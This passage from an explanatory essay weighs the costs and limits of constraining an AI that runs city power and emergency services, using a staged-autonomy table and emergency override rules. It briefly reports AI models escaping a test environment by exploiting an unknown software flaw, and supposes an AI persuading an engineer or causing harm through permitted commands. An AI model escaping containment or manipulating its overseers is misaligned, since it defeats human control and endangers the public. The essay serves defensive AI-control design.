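This problem occurred in San Francisco during a blackout on 20 December 2025. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm the safest choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The engineer Missy Cummings said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi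 Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance. Waymo later began giving its cars more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive.

Before the storm, engineers in the invented city could approve 30 of the 40 kinds of request because the resulting actions are easy to undo. The remaining ten, which include reconnecting lines where crews have been working, would then take 15 minutes to review. Each crew also padlocks the line's switch open, so even an approved command cannot close it until the crew removes the lock.

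### What the design would cost

The 40-minute delay is the most visible cost of the storm but one of the smallest. The 3,000 homes would have used 4 megawatt-hours in that time. At $8,000 a megawatt-hour, the higher of the two values in the earlier rationing example, the loss is $32,000. That figure would be far too low if the cold killed someone or a patient's medical equipment stopped.

The main cost is staff. The city that let its staff leave went from 60 operators to 21 in ten years. The table shows the extra cost of the redesigned city, using invented but plausible figures.

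| Cost | Assumption | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Operators who stay in practice | 39 more people at $150,000 each | $5.85 million |
| Engineers who approve requests | Ten people, to keep two on duty at all times | $1.5 million |
| Less efficient plans | 1% of a $250 million electricity bill | $2.5 million |
| Gateways, monitors and backups | $15 million spread over ten years | $1.5 million |
| Delays in storms | Five like the one above | $0.16 million |
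| Total | | About $11.5 million |

In the earlier example, a shutdown cost a city with practised staff $450 million less than it cost a city that depended on the AI. The hardened design would save that much each time the city had to switch the AI off, so it would pay for itself if that happened more than once every 39 years (450 ÷ 11.5), even if it never prevented a catastrophe.

The 1% loss of efficiency is the least certain figure. If the limits made the AI's plans 10% worse, the total would rise to $34 million, and the design would break even only if the city switched the AI off about every 13 years. Limiting every operator to small changes was very costly in Tapia and colleagues' simulated grid, so engineers should measure this loss before setting the limits.

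The burden of added complexity is harder to estimate. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design a separate switching rule for each use. Monitors can also take over unnecessarily. If the city has 200 of them and each does this once every five years, there will be 40 unnecessary handovers a year. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) identifies sudden handovers as a problem in themselves and proposes blending the two controllers' commands instead.

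More funding would not remove every obstacle. Thapa and colleagues point out that infrastructure runs continuously, so there are few chances for testing, and that suppliers often conceal how their AI works. Security teams often lack AI expertise as well.

### What if a limit blocks a rescue?

In an unforeseen emergency, the best action may be one the limits forbid. During the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, headquarters ordered the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, to stop pumping seawater into an overheating reactor. He secretly continued, and many people later credited him with limiting the disaster. A system that strictly enforced headquarters' orders would have stopped him.

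The redesigned city can reduce this danger with emergency authority. Two people can give the AI wider operating rights over one service for one hour, without changing the safety systems or the logs. The rights then expire unless the two people renew them. Staff rehearse this, so granting the rights takes two or three minutes instead of 40. If staff have to grant them several times a year for the same reason, the ordinary limit is probably wrong and engineers should change it.

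This would not help when a rescue had to happen within seconds and nobody had approved anything like it. The city would then suffer a loss that an AI with unimpeded access might have prevented. No hardened design can rule out such losses. The case for accepting them depends on how often an AI would break a limit wisely and how often by mistake, and there is no good record of either. Yoshida's example is also weak support for unimpeded access, because he had authority over only one plant and his superiors could have removed him.

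### What if the AI outgrows its limits?

A very capable AI might find a way around the barriers. In the Hugging Face incident, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), OpenAI's models got out of their test environment partly by finding and exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. A city might use the same kind of ordinary software for its command gateway.

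Sha's sorting example offers some reassurance, because its guarantee holds for any fast program, however clever, but only if that program cannot corrupt the checker or the slow program. Sha describes building the simple controller into a chip, so that faults in the operating system cannot affect it. A city can similarly use one-way gateways with no physical return path, relays that need a physical key, and safety devices with no network connection, so that finding a software flaw is not enough to bypass them.

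An AI could still persuade an engineer to turn it, or do harm with permitted commands. Limits on totals and a second reviewer reduce these risks but don't remove them. ASD's ACSC recommends regularly testing whether an agent can get past its safeguards, including human approval, and using the results to strengthen them.

If the AI gets past a barrier in one of these tests, the city should connect the AI to less equipment until engineers fix the weakness. The city should also keep the barrier, because it still protects against ordinary accidents and less skilled attackers.

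### What if competition wears the limits down?

A company that drops its safeguards saves money, and its rivals may feel they have to do the same. In the invented city, the company would save up to $11.5 million a year. The catastrophe it risks might not happen for decades, long after the managers who dropped the safeguards have left.

Grid companies are under less of this pressure than most firms, because they are usually local monopolies and regulators can let them recover safety costs from customers. The pressure is stronger on AI suppliers competing for contracts and on governments that fear falling behind other countries. Limits can also weaken without competition. For example, after five years without an incident, a quarterly drill may look like a waste of a shift.

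Voluntary guidance cannot prevent this. The American grid's reliability standards were voluntary during the 2003 blackout and became compulsory in 2007, under a law Congress passed in 2005. A country that wanted to keep its limits would need similar rules for AI, with inspectors who can watch drills and fine companies that skip them. International competition is harder to deal with, because no authority can enforce such rules on every country.

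### Widening and withdrawing authority

The limits do not have to stay where they start. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and to increase autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. The invented city could do this in five stages, separately for each service:

| Stage | What the AI may do | What the city needs to see before the next stage |
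|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read data and record what it would have done | 3,000 plans in a row with none unsafe |
| 2 | Advise operators | Operators rarely find a safety fault in its advice, and still work well without it |
| 3 | Act after approval | A full year of service, and tests by people trying to trick it |
| 4 | Act alone on listed, reversible actions | Drills in which staff take over within 15 minutes |
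| 5 | Act alone within wider limits | A review every year to keep them |

The city in the storm had reached the fourth stage. None of the stages lets the AI change its own limits.

The 3,000 plans come from the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one plan in 1,000 is unsafe, the city needs 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 safe plans in a row. At 30 plans a day, this takes 100 days. That is far quicker than the 1,500 system-years needed for full access, because engineers can count unsafe plans, which do no harm while the AI cannot send commands.

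Plans made on quiet days provide little evidence of how well the AI would plan in a storm. If the city has three storms a year and each produces 200 plans, collecting 3,000 storm plans takes five years, and plans from the same storm are too similar to count as fully independent. Simulations could supply some of the missing plans. In the meantime, the AI might act alone in calm weather but need approval for most actions in a storm.

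Lowering the AI's authority should be much easier than raising it. Any operator on duty can move it down a stage immediately, while moving it up takes two people and a week's notice. The AI also returns to the first stage for a while after a model update, because the evidence came from the old version. ASD's ACSC recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and CISA wants operators to set performance thresholds below which a process returns to non-AI control.

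If the AI starts misrouting ambulances during a storm, dispatchers can take over the queue immediately. The AI can keep rerouting power, under closer watch, until the grid's staff are ready to take over.
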